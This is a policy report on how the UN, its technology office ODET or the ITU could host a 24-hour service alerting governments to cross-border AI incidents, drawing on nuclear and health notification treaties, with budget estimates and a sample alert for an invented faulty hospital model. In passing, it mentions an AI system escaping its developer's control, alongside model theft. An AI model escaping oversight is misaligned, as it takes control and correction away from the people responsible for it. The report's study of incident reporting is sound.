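Article 7 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires each state to name a contact point. These contact points and the IAEA's own must be available continuously. Article 3 allows but does not require states to report accidents outside the convention's scope. Article 1's list of facilities omits nuclear weapons, so reporting a weapons accident is voluntary. AI negotiators would probably have to accept a similar gap for military systems.

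The convention is weak on enforcement. If a dispute lasts more than a year, a party can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of this procedure when it joins. A state can also leave with one year's notice. But the convention needed only three states to take effect. United Nations Treaty Series (1986) lists Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, which all consented on the day the convention opened for signature.

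A firmer treaty duty does not guarantee that states will share information either. On 25 June 2025, Iran's parliament adopted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to the IAEA (2025), the agency's head replied that a national law could not create obligations for the agency and that Iran's inspection agreement remained in force. A year later, the United States was still seeking support for a resolution demanding an account of Iran's bombed nuclear sites and enriched uranium, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Draft Resolution at IAEA Demands Iran Open Up on Sites* (2026). This dispute is about inspections and follows military attacks, so it is a poor guide to how states report accidents. It does show that a treaty gives others the right to complain when a government withholds information but does not ensure that they receive it.

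### Why companies come in only through national law

In both regimes, the duty to notify falls on states. An AI treaty would very likely work the same way, although the company usually knows first. When a developer discovers that its model has been stolen, no UN body can order it to report the theft. Its own government has to pass a law requiring the report, which then goes from the company to a national authority, the contact point and finally the host.

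A treaty might give governments 24 hours to notify the UN, but if national law gives companies two weeks to tell the government, the alert could come two weeks late without anyone breaking a rule. An AI treaty should therefore also require each state to set a deadline for its companies. The Health Regulations impose a weaker duty, requiring governments to adjust their laws or administrative arrangements so that their national authorities and focal points can do their work.

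Such a treaty could build on the reporting duties that already exist in the EU and California. A state without any reporting law could join the treaty but have almost nothing to send. The host could also accept notifications directly from companies, as a Secretariat office could under a simple resolution. These notifications would be voluntary, and a company's lawyers would want to know what the host would do with any confidential information it received.

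### Confidentiality and immunities

Any form of host can promise to keep information confidential, but the legal basis differs. Article VII of the IAEA Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The UN Charter has no such clause for the Secretariat, but the UN's staff regulations require discretion about unpublished information. These regulations would cover a Secretariat office and the UN staff who serve a subsidiary organ. The Assembly can change them, so a company might trust a treaty clause more.

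Immunity protects the host's files from outsiders. Article 105 of the Charter gives the UN the privileges and immunities it needs for its work in each member state, and gives its officials those they need to act independently. A 1946 convention makes the UN immune from legal process and its archives inviolable, so a court in a country that has joined the convention cannot order the UN to hand over a developer's notification. A Secretariat office or a subsidiary organ would have this protection from its first day. A similar 1947 convention covers specialized agencies, but states have to join it and apply it to each agency. A new related organization would need its own agreement.

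These protections would not make a company's secret completely safe. A court could still order the company to produce its own copy, and immunity does not stop hackers. A developer may worry more about the recipients, since an alert to 193 governments would reach rivals of its home state and perhaps whoever stole the model.

The notification rules therefore matter as much as the immunities. Under the nuclear convention, recipients may use the detailed information freely unless the notifying state, rather than the company, chose to give it in confidence. The WHO sends information to governments in confidence and decides later whether to make it public. An AI host should separate the warning from the evidence. Hospitals need to know which product to switch off and which signs to look for, but they rarely need the system logs and never need details of how to repeat an attack. The logs could stay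 with a few analysts.

National security secrets are harder to protect by legal means. If a stolen model could help an attacker break into military networks, the developer's home government may refuse to give the UN the details, whatever the treaty's terms. The host could still ask for a minimal notice that a serious theft had occurred and that other developers should check their systems.

### The case for a light office and the case for a treaty body

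Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) argued in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that it was too early to launch an international AI organization. Their working paper for the United Nations University, which was not peer reviewed, considers several models, including the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They pointed out that inspectors need agreed standards, that only a few dozen leading experts were then evaluating advanced models, and that recent treaty talks on other subjects had failed or dragged on for years. Civil aviation standards take about two years to adopt, and a leading AI model is out of date by then. They also thought the United States would want support for its own regulators before it accepted international ones. They wanted the UN to build consensus and bring companies and regulators together instead.

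Most of these arguments, like the Advisory Body's reasons for not proposing an agency, have much less force against a duty to notify. A government does not need a global standard for safe models to report that a model has been stolen. Even the speed of AI progress is less of a problem, because a duty to report serious harm does not have to name particular technologies. The remaining objection is that any treaty is difficult to get, and this is the best reason to begin with a light office. The office could build its contact list and learn from false alarms while governments negotiated.

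The opposite view is that a voluntary service will fail when it is needed most. Ahmed's *Governing Global Existential AI Risks* draws on the IAEA's history to propose an International Data-Based Systems Agency within the UN, in partnership with the G20, as a central regulator. Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* calls for the same agency and would also give it a role in deciding which AI products may go on sale. A treaty body could have a secure budget, a confidentiality clause that companies trusted and a legal duty on governments to report. If a state hid an incident, others could accuse it of breaching that duty, which they could not do under a resolution.

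But the power to approve products would make an alerting service harder to create. Governments that might accept a duty to report a stolen model would fight over who could keep their companies' products off the market. Companies would also be less willing to report problems voluntarily to the body that licensed them. The IAEA's members put accident reporting in a separate convention, which counts against combining these tasks.

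The better plan is to start with a small UN body that runs on voluntary notifications, and to negotiate a short treaty modeled on the 1986 nuclear convention, adding a power like the WHO's to act on unofficial reports. The treaty would not need every major power at the start, though it would be worth far less without the United States and China. The European Union could partly make up for their absence if the treaty, like the nuclear convention, were open to regional organizations of states that have the power to make agreements in its field. The EU could then join and, if its own confidentiality rules allowed, pass on what American companies report to it about models they sell in Europe.

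## A Secretariat office: the technology office or a new one

The UN's technology office, ODET, could accept a notification of an AI incident today and forward it to governments, at least during working hours, but it could do little to check the notification first. ODET is still the natural starting point for a light, voluntary service because it already exists, works on AI and reports directly to the Secretary-General. The choice between expanding it and creating a new office depends more on mandate and staff than on money, since even a separate office would cost only about $5 million a year.

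### What governments asked ODET to do

In 2019, a panel on digital cooperation suggested that the Secretary-General appoint a technology envoy. According to UN ODET's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, the panel thought an envoy might "identify over-the-horizon concerns" that called for better cooperation. This would have been a kind of warning role, though for slow trends. The Secretary-General planned a more modest role, in which the envoy would advise senior UN officials on technology and give governments, companies and civil society a "first port of call" at the UN. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, has held the post since June 2022.

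Member states at the United Nations then used the Global Digital Compact to request an office that would absorb the envoy's staff and "facilitate system-wide coordination". The General Assembly approved it on 24 December 2024, and ODET opened eight days later. According to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, a notice from a civil society project, the office has five functions:

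- advising senior UN officials on technology trends
- serving as advocate and focal point for digital cooperation
- facilitating policy dialogue on new technologies
- strengthening coordination within the UN system
- supporting the follow-up to the Compact

The functions on this list do not suggest that ODET would operate around the clock. The last function is the broadest, and UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), the press release for the office's opening, includes the Compact's decisions on AI governance in it. But governments left incident sharing out of the Compact. Gill could reasonably treat an occasional notification as a matter for the UN's focal point on technology. A standing service that warned 193 governments would need a clearer mandate from the Assembly, if only because it would need money.

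ODET's staff support expert bodies, organize meetings and help developing countries build AI capacity. The office also has a laboratory in Valencia, Spain, that shares practical experience of AI governance. UN ODET's *Who we are* lists panels, reports, agreements and conferences as the office's milestones, but no emergency operations.

ODET's place in the hierarchy is its main advantage. Gill is an Under-Secretary-General, the rank of a department head, and reports directly to the Secretary-General. His authority over the rest of the UN is much weaker. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the expert committee that advises the Assembly on budgets, records that the Secretary-General's representatives promised "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". If Gill asked the ITU for an engineer in the middle of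 the night, the ITU could refuse.

### A small staff of programme officers

The envoy's office had eleven positions at the end of November 2024, two of them vacant. The nine people in post were Gill, three programme management officers, two administrative staff and three junior professional officers, who are young staff whose governments usually pay for them. None had a job title in engineering, computer science or security.

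Job titles are an imperfect guide to technical AI expertise, since a programme officer may have a degree in machine learning. The UN does not appear to have published a count of ODET staff with this expertise. Even if several have it, an office of this size could not keep an analyst on call every night while doing its ordinary work.

Secretary-General António Guterres asked for 16 posts for the technology office on the UN's regular budget, which all member states must fund. Six were existing posts that donors had funded, and ten would have been new. The new staff would have worked on policy research, partnerships, coordination, reporting and administration, so the office would still have had no dedicated incident analyst.

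The budget advisers supported the six conversions and opposed all ten new posts. They wanted a clearer account of ODET's activities and of how its coordinating role would fit with existing arrangements. In the Fifth Committee, where member states negotiate the budget, the British delegate was disappointed by the advisers' cuts to the wider package, and the American delegate supported the agreements behind it, according to UN Press' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*. CADE reports that the committee nevertheless followed the advisers on ODET. ODET therefore began with six regular-budget posts, roughly the number needed to staff one desk around the clock.

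Guterres had requested about $2.7 million for ODET in 2025, rising to $3.4 million in 2026, when the new staff would have been in place for a full year. Before that, the envoy's office depended heavily on donors. It received $5.3 million in voluntary contributions between January 2021 and November 2024. The European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave more than 60 percent of this. Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation also contributed, but the governments of the United States and China did not.

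Donations would be a poor basis for an alerting function because grants end, and a donor with ties to a technology company might be unhappy if an alert named that company. Regular funding is steadier, but it would not remove political pressure from the United States and China, which pay the largest shares of it and whose companies are most likely to be involved.

### The candidates already share staff

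The candidates governments would choose between already share some work. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, Gill and ODET coordinate its secretariat, which includes people from the ITU and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The United Nations (2026) gave the Global Dialogue a joint secretariat made up of the Secretary-General's executive office, the ITU, ODET and UNESCO. The ITU and UNESCO also serve as secretariat for a working group on AI that has brought interested UN bodies together since 2020.

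These links could help an alerting function, because ODET's staff already know whom to call at the ITU and the Secretary-General's office is involved in the same work. They could also slow it down. If a government reported a stolen model, Gill might wait for the ITU's technical view, the ITU might regard the theft as a matter for the Secretary-General, and the Secretary-General's office might ask Gill for advice. Before any service opened, one named official would need the authority to send an alert without the other entities' agreement.

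ODET's position in the Panel's secretariat also gives it no power to assign work to the Panel. The secretariat provides logistical, administrative and other support when the Panel requests it, and does not direct the scientific work. Gill could ask a Panel member for help with a suspicious incident, but could not put that member on a roster.

Digital work was already spread across the UN system in 2021, when the envoy's office and the UN's economics department surveyed more than 40 entities and received over 500 submissions about digital activities. The Secretary-General's representatives cited this dispersal in arguing for ODET, saying that no existing entity had a broad enough mandate to coordinate the work. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Governance Needs the IGF* takes the opposite view, preferring to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed forum on internet policy, rather than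 create ODET. A new UN body that sent AI alerts would face the same objection, and its supporters would have to show that it did something no existing body does, which should be easy if its desk answers at night.

### One notification passed through ODET

Suppose a health ministry writes to ODET early on a Saturday morning. An AI model that several hospitals use has begun to recommend dangerous drug doses, and the ministry has heard of similar cases in a neighboring country. It does not know whether the developer has changed the model or someone has attacked it.

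ODET could receive the message, because no rule prevents a government from writing to the UN's focal point for technology. ODET could also open a case without anyone's permission. But unless one of its staff happened to check the inbox, the case might not open until Monday. The ministry might also leave out the model version, because ODET has no standard form with a field for it.

Triage is the weakest step. Somebody would have to compare the two countries' cases, question the developer and perhaps read system logs. ODET has no legal power to demand an answer and lists no analyst who could interpret one. It could ask an AI safety institute for help, but without an agreement in place, the institute's lawyers might need the first day to decide whether it could reply. The Panel made the incident at Hugging Face the subject of its first thematic brief, which ODET presents in *Global Cooperation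 on AI Governance*. Such a brief helps governments learn from an incident, but it is too slow for deciding whether hospitals should stop using a model.

Deciding would be easier because Gill could take the matter straight to the Secretary-General, without assembling a committee of member states. But he would have no agreed threshold for warning governments. If he warned them about this case but not about a similar one from another country, he would struggle to prove that he had treated both countries alike.

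ODET could then send the message to every country's diplomatic mission in New York, and the missions could forward it to their capitals. This would reach governments in principle, but not necessarily the official who can tell hospitals to switch to manual procedures. ODET has met many officials, and 163 countries were represented at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. It would still have to ask each government to name a contact point, then call it regularly to make sure that someone answers.

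Many poorer countries would need help to set up such an office. ODET is already working on AI capacity with the African Telecommunications Union, a partnership announced in July 2026 in UN ODET's *News and Resources*. An alerting function could use partnerships like this to find and train contact points, but a training program does not by itself pay for staff to answer calls on weekends.

If the case had to go further, Gill could ask the Secretary-General to call the developer's chief executive, invite the affected governments to a meeting or, in the most serious cases, use his power under Article 99 of the Charter to bring the matter to the Security Council. None of this would oblige the company to withdraw its model, but ODET's closeness to the Secretary-General would be valuable when escalating a case.

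ODET could therefore receive and forward notifications now, but slowly and without vouching for them. It should not advertise this as an alerting function, because a ministry that believes the UN has read its message may wait for advice instead of calling its neighbors. It would then be worse off than if it had never written.

### Chatham House's case for using the safety institutes

Chatham House would give ODET a smaller task. It finds that governments in a crisis usually fall back on arrangements they already have, so it wants them to draft agreements and procedures in advance. One precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of climate-warming gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years when the politics finally allowed agreement.

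ODET would draft protocols for cross-border AI incidents. According to Chatham House, protocols have an advantage over a treaty because an organization can use its own procedures when a crisis affects its mandate, without waiting for all its members to agree. A protocol might state who checks a report, who approves an alert and what the alert must contain. ODET's current staff could write a first version.

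ODET's mandate does not mention incidents, so a government that disliked an alert could say that Gill had no authority to send it. The protocol would also bind only his office, so the ITU, UNESCO and the member states could ignore it unless they had already accepted it. An Assembly resolution endorsing the protocol would largely solve this problem, though it would take negotiation.

Chatham House prefers to have rapid-response teams from the AI safety institutes handle the emergency itself, rather than slow, consensus-driven forums. It would start with teams from allied countries, which already trust each other and share intelligence through groups such as the G7 and the Five Eyes partnership of five English-speaking countries. It considers this the best starting point under current political conditions and leaves open a formal international organization later.

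The argument about expertise is convincing. ODET could not quickly hire a team to match the leading institutes, and it would make little sense for the UN to try. The argument about speed is weaker against a Secretariat office whose head already has authority to send alerts. A national institute could easily be slower if it had to clear every foreign warning with its intelligence services.

The stronger reply is that the UN has universal membership. A group of allies would leave other countries dependent on its goodwill, and Chinese officials would have reason to call its warning about a Chinese model an attempt to hurt a competitor. The institutes could find it just as awkward to warn about a company in their own country, since they depend on its cooperation for access to its models. A UN warning could still be wrong, but it would be harder to dismiss as the work of a rival bloc.

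Institutes should do most of the technical work, and the UN should send the alert. The host would still need a few analysts of its own who could question an institute's findings, and it would need agreements with institutes in more than one political bloc. If an institute refused to let the host pass on even a short warning, the UN could say that it had received a serious report and was still checking it.

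### What a separate office would add

The Assembly could give a new office a single task and authorize its head to send alerts without clearance from anyone else. ODET, by contrast, has to advocate for digital cooperation, build partnerships with technology companies and look for donors. If it also sent alerts, its small staff would be in the uncomfortable position of seeking a company's support while warning the world about that company's product. This resembles the IAEA's double role of promoting and policing nuclear technology, although ODET has no policing power.

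A new office would also have a duty roster and secure channels from the start. The budget ODET requested for 2025 was far from enough to pay for these. It included $6,400 for telephone, internet and copying, and $63,600 for data processing and website development, which is normal for a policy office. An alerting function would also need encrypted connections to contact points, a backup for when the internet fails, and regular exercises to test both.

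Two small UN offices give a rough guide to the cost. The UN Youth Office has 16 regular-budget posts, the same number that Guterres sought for ODET. He estimated that ODET's 16 posts would cost $3.14 million in 2026, an average of about $196,000 each. In the same report, the United Nations put the yearly cost of one experienced professional (grade P-4) in Geneva at $219,800.

The estimate below keeps the total at 16 posts. Seven duty officers would staff one desk around the clock, with some allowance for absences and training, and five technical analysts would take turns on call.

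| Item | Basis for the estimate | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 duty officers | $219,800 each | $1.54 million |
| 5 technical analysts | $219,800 each | $1.10 million |
| Head, lawyer, contact-point manager and administrator | Average cost of ODET's proposed posts | $0.78 million |
| Travel, equipment and other running costs | ODET's request for 2026 | $0.30 million |
| Secure channels and exercises | Assumption | $1.00 million |
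| **Total** | | **$4.72 million** |

The last item is a guess, and the estimate for analysts may be too low because AI companies compete for the same people. The roster provides only one duty officer at a time. A second person on every shift would bring the total to nearly $6.3 million. Having UNOCC, the Secretariat's existing watch room, answer at night might reduce that total.

Placing the desk inside ODET would save perhaps two or three of the four management and support posts, or around $500,000 a year, which is too little to decide where it should go. The better choice is probably a separate unit within ODET, with its own mandate from the Assembly and a head who can send an alert without Gill's approval. The unit would be less independent than a new office, but it could use ODET's contacts and administration. Governments that have refused ODET ten new posts may also find a new unit easier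 to accept than another organization.

### The cuts and the change of Secretary-General

The Assembly refused those ten posts before the worst of the budget cuts. In March 2025, Guterres launched UN80, a reform program to reduce costs, review the tasks member states have given the UN and reorganize its structure. The first UN budget proposal for 2026 included additional resources for ODET, but Guterres then revised the whole budget downward.

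In the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), the Secretary-General proposed spending $3.24 billion, 15.1 percent less than the 2025 budget. Posts would fall by 18.8 percent to 11,594, a loss of nearly 2,700. He aimed the reductions mainly at the larger departments. The budget advisers accepted most of the plan and restored only about $1 million worth of the posts he wanted to abolish, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80* (2025). The Assembly adopted the 2026 budget on 30 December 2025. It totals $3.45 billion, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

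An alerting office costing $4.72 million would take about 0.14 percent of that budget, but delegates who have just abolished thousands of posts would still have to explain why they were creating 16. Their best argument would be that the office directly serves each of their governments. A delegate from a country with no AI safety institute could make that argument more easily than an American or British delegate.

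An approved UN budget only authorizes spending, and the cash arrives only when governments pay their contributions. IISD reported that late and incomplete payments had complicated the negotiations over the 2026 budget. Cash shortages would harm an alerting desk more than a policy office, where two vacant posts might delay a report by a month. If the desk lost two of its seven duty officers, the remaining five could barely cover the week, and losing a third would leave some nights with nobody on duty. Governments would therefore need to protect these posts from hiring freezes or set aside a reserve before the service opened.

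Member states are considering the 2027 budget this autumn. The United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)* lists the budget documents, which again include a section on overall policymaking, the part of the budget that has funded ODET. If the Assembly follows last year's timetable, it will adopt the budget in the final days of December. Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will take office in January with a budget proposed under Guterres.

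The new Secretary-General may also want a different technology envoy or a different structure. A personal promise from Guterres or Gill to run an alerting desk would therefore count for little after this year, whereas a mandate from the Assembly would remain in force. Governments can add money outside the main budget proposal, as they did for ODET. Guterres submitted his request for the office on 8 November 2024, and the Assembly approved it less than seven weeks later.

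The high-level review of the Compact, due in 2027, is a convenient time for governments to add incident notifications to ODET's mandate. If they waited for the review and then for the normal budget cycle, the first full year of funding would be 2028. In the meantime, ODET's existing staff could draft the protocol, prepare a notification form and start collecting contact points.

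## The International Telecommunication Union as host

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) could send a warning about an AI incident to almost every government in a format that computers can read, but verifying the warning would be much harder. It has tried something similar before, with a cyber threat response center in Malaysia that about 150 states joined, though the United States did not.

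### How the ITU works

European governments founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. Today it coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, writes technical standards and helps poorer countries build networks. As a specialized agency, it has its own treaty, made up of a Constitution and a Convention. Its 194 member states are all UN members plus the Holy See. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations also belong to it, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026).

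Company engineers do much of the technical work. They sit beside government experts in the study groups that draft standards, while the ITU's own staff mostly organize the process. Companies have far less influence over what the ITU is for. At the Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest body, they are observers without a vote and rarely get to speak in the main meetings, as Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains. (The Internet Society is a non-profit organization that campaigns for an open internet, and is one of these members.)

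The conference takes place every four years. Governments use it to set the ITU's strategy and finances, elect its leaders and, if they wish, amend the treaty. Between conferences, a Council of 48 states governs the organization. The Council that members elected in November 2026 includes the United States and China but not Russia (Business News This Week, *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, 2026).

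Member states also elect the ITU's five top officials, whereas the UN Secretary-General appoints the heads of Secretariat departments. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term as the ITU's secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes. She cannot run for a third, so she has less reason to fear a government that dislikes an alert than a first-term successor, who would need that government's vote to be re-elected.

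The ITU spends about 165 million Swiss francs a year. Each government chooses how many units it will contribute, within limits on how quickly it can reduce the number, so an angry member can legally pay less. The desk, costed at $4.72 million for the Secretariat, would take 2 or 3 percent of the ITU's annual spending, a far larger share than it would take of the UN's. The Council approved the 2026–2027 budget in June 2025 (ITU, 2025), so the desk would have to wait for the next budget unless the ITU found savings or donors.

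### What the treaty provides on emergencies

Article 40 of the ITU Constitution requires international telecommunication services to give absolute priority to messages about safety of life, and to exceptionally urgent epidemiological messages from the World Health Organization. Under Article 46, radio stations must accept distress calls from anyone and act on them immediately. These rules govern how operators carry a message but don't specify who decides to send it. They would cover an alert about an AI model that was giving hospitals dangerous advice. It is less certain that they would cover an alert about a stolen model, because the theft might not yet have put anyone's life in danger.

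Article 35 is closer to an alerting function. It lets a state suspend international telecommunications, provided that it immediately notifies all the other members through the ITU's secretary-general. The ITU already has a small relay role, much like the International Atomic Energy Agency's for nuclear accidents. But the state has to report only the suspension, so a government that disconnected its networks to contain a runaway AI system would not have to disclose the system.

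The ITU does judge one kind of incident, harmful radio interference. In 2024, several European governments complained of interference with their satellites. The Radio Regulations Board, a body of 12 elected experts, concluded that the signals came from Russian territory and asked Russia to stop. This technical finding against a powerful member counts in the ITU's favor. However, the board's members are radio specialists who work part-time and meet only a few times a year.

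### Carrying warnings

Most of the ITU's current work on warnings is part of Early Warnings for All, a UN campaign that Guterres launched in 2022. It aims to protect everyone from dangerous weather and other natural hazards by the end of 2027. The UN's disaster risk office leads on understanding the risks, the World Meteorological Organization on detection and forecasting, the ITU on getting warnings to people, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation on preparing communities to respond.

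When a cyclone approaches, meteorologists judge whether it is dangerous. The ITU helps countries introduce warning systems in advance, such as cell broadcast, which sends a message to every compatible phone within range of a mast. AI has no equivalent of the meteorologists, at least none with worldwide membership, and creating one would be the hardest part of building an alerting function.

The usual format for such warnings is the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP). OASIS, a standards consortium, published it in 2004, and the ITU adopted it in 2007 as Recommendation X.1303. A CAP message is a short file of labelled fields. The sender fills it in once, and phone networks, sirens, broadcasters and websites each use the fields they need.

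Below are the main fields for the invented case of the hospital model that recommends dangerous drug doses, here called Model D.

| Field | Purpose | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| identifier | Unique reference | AI-2027-0042 |
| sender | Organization that sends the message | un-ai-alert-desk |
| sent | Time of sending, here in universal time | 2027-03-06T07:40:00-00:00 |
| status | Separates real alerts from tests and exercises | Actual |
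| msgType | New alert, update or cancellation | Alert |
| scope | Public or limited circulation | Restricted |
| restriction | Who may receive it | National contact points, health ministries and hospitals |
| category | Type of hazard | Health |
| event | Short name | Dangerous dosing advice from an AI model |
| responseType | Kind of action | Execute (carry out a prepared plan) |
| urgency | How soon to act | Immediate |
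| severity | How bad the threat is | Severe |
| certainty | How sure the sender is | Likely |
| expires | When the information lapses | 2027-03-07T07:40:00-00:00 |
| description | What has happened | Hospitals in two countries report that Model D, version 4.2, recommends up to ten times the normal dose of some drugs. The cause is unknown. |
| instruction | What to do | Stop using Model D for dosing, switch to manual checks and report similar cases. |
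| parameter | Extra data that the sender defines | Model version: 4.2. AI confirmed as cause: no. |
| areaDesc | Affected area | All countries where hospitals use Model D |

Most of this suits an AI alert. The host could send an unverified warning within minutes and follow it with an update or a cancellation, which the recipient's software would link to the original. The status field would keep officials from mistaking an exercise for an emergency. If governments agreed on labels for products and versions, a hospital's computers could flag the faulty model automatically.

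The area field fits badly because it is meant for a place, such as a district or a shape on a map, and a model that runs in the cloud has customers in many places. The certainty field is also too simple, because it takes one value for the whole event. A duty officer may be sure that patients received the wrong doses but quite unsure whether the model caused the errors. In the example, she records her doubt about the cause under "parameter", where it is useful only if the recipient's software is set up to read it. The ITU's study groups are good at settling details like these.

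They cannot help the duty officer choose between "Likely" and "Possible". In CAP, "Likely" means a probability of more than about 50 percent. A weather forecaster can base that judgment on measurements and decades of records, but the duty officer has no such records for AI failures and would depend on technical analysts.

### The cyber response center in Malaysia

In 2006, Malaysia's prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, announced the organization that became the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats, or IMPACT. His government gave it $13 million to start. In 2008, IMPACT signed an agreement with the ITU to become the operational home of the ITU's cybersecurity program, so any ITU member could join IMPACT and use its services. It opened its headquarters in Cyberjaya, near Kuala Lumpur, in 2009.

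Its main facility was the Global Response Centre, which the founders compared to the Centers for Disease Control in the United States. They promised an early warning system that would combine threat data from many sources in real time, and a secure platform where experts from different countries could work together during a cyberattack. The alerting function that people are asking for now would do nearly the same for AI incidents.

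About 150 states eventually joined IMPACT, which offered them training and advice that appealed most to developing countries. The United States, which had perhaps the best view of the world's networks of any government, stayed out. It had long resisted a larger security role for the ITU and could exchange intelligence with its allies directly. Much of IMPACT's threat data came from security companies such as Kaspersky and Symantec.

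The ITU's best-known warning came in 2012, after it asked the Russian company Kaspersky to investigate malware that had been deleting data from computers in the Middle East. During the search, Kaspersky found a different program, an unusually elaborate spying tool called Flame. An ITU official told Reuters that the agency was preparing its most serious cyber warning so far. Three weeks later, The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together.

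The ITU had warned its members about a tool that one of the most powerful of them had apparently helped to build. It could do so because it described the danger without naming a culprit, and because its evidence came from a company outside American control. The episode is less impressive for its speed, since Flame had been spreading for at least two years before Kaspersky found it.

Outside investigators may not be able to study AI incidents the way they study malware. Malware leaves copies on victims' machines, where any competent security company can examine them. If thieves steal a model, the traces are mostly in the developer's own logs. An independent laboratory could still test a faulty product that is on sale, but it would have little to examine after a theft or after an internal system escaped its developer's control. An ITU alerting desk could sign up 150 governments and still miss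 these thefts and escapes unless the United States and China agreed to report them.

Most of IMPACT's other work was slower. It assessed whether dozens of countries were ready to run a national incident response team, helped some of them set one up, and organized training and joint exercises. This development work had lasting value but did not need a worldwide watch room.

IMPACT ended with much less publicity than it began. By the later 2010s, the ITU was offering training, exercises and help with national teams under its own name. It did not replace the Global Response Centre with another watch room. The UN's current directory of cyber contact points came from a separate process in the General Assembly.

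### The ITU's AI work and the Doha conference

ITU's *International Telecommunication Union’s Contribution to the priority theme* dates the organization's work on AI to 2017 and describes the original aim as finding practical uses for the technology. *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (eTrade for all, 2026) reports that the ITU's AI for Good summit and a related forum brought more than 12,000 people from 177 countries to Geneva in July 2026. The ITU also develops AI standards, is part of the joint secretariats that support the UN's newer AI bodies, and publishes an annual report on AI governance policies and trends.

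In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), Bogdan-Martin grouped all the organization's AI activities under "Solutions and Knowledge, Skills and Capacity, Standards and Policy". A desk that takes incident reports at night would not fit naturally under any of these headings.

The ITU's formal mandate on AI is narrower than the summit suggests. In Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), governments asked the ITU to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies), to help build networks that can support AI, and to share information and advice, particularly with developing countries. An AI system that brought down a phone network would fit this mandate well, but a model that recommended dangerous drug doses would fit it poorly.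 The resolution also recognizes the World Health Organization's role in digital health.

Member states could have widened the mandate at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, Qatar, from 9 to 27 November 2026. The conference had six proposals to revise Resolution 214, one each from the United States, Australia, and African, Arab and European groups, and one jointly from China, India and Vietnam. In *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article on CircleID, the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski objects to the American proposal and calls the other five modest. He says the United States wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. Most people would count an alerting function as AI governance, so the American proposal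 would probably have ruled the ITU out as a host.

Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, which collect its decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU published a list of agreed priorities, which IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reproduces. On AI, members want the ITU to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and help developing countries acquire skills. The list includes nothing about reporting or assessing AI incidents.

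Supporters might also cite another priority, in which governments agreed to support "resilient, comprehensive emergency and disaster systems for all hazards", and argue that a failing AI model is a hazard. But the same item also discusses emergency connectivity for humanitarian aid, so delegates probably had floods and earthquakes in mind, and a government that opposed the function would say so.

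The outcome of the American proposal is not yet public. CircleID reports that the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the last day of the conference but restricted them to authorized users. The published priorities allow for work on AI standards, but they do not show whether the final resolution limits work on governance. Anyone who wants the ITU to host an alerting function would need to find this out first. The next regular conference is due in 2030.

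### The case for the ITU

The ITU easily meets the requirement of universal legitimacy. Its members include every country that would receive an alert, and the United States and China both take it seriously enough to seek seats on its Council. Its work with national regulators and phone companies also gives it contacts in countries that have no AI safety institute.

The ITU's company members are also an advantage, since companies will usually be the first to know about an AI incident. This advantage is limited, however, because the employee who attends a study group on video compression is unlikely to be the one who learns that a model has been stolen. In Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on security standards, complains that some Western executives barely know the organization.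 He contrasts them with his friends in China, who had planned and organized their participation.

If Taddei is right, an ITU desk might start with better connections to Chinese companies than to American ones. That would be useful because other Western-led proposals have the opposite imbalance, but it could also make American officials more suspicious of the desk. Bogdan-Martin is American, which might reassure them until her term ends, but could equally lead other governments to ask why an American was warning the world about a Chinese product.

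### The case against it

ITU members prefer to decide by consensus, so here too an official would need standing authority to send alerts. The Council can meet outside its normal calendar. RCC's *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026) describes one such meeting, held on 25 August 2026 to consider whether Doha was safe enough for the conference, but the secretariat had already been monitoring the situation since discussions in April.

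Political exposure is a more serious weakness, as a dispute from the same year shows. The United Arab Emirates and its neighbors accused Iran of attacking their telecommunications networks. The Council adopted their resolution by consensus, according to *ITU Council adopts historic UAE-led resolution condemning Iranian attacks* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. The resolution condemned attacks on civilian networks and asked for monitoring, assessment and reporting of the effects.

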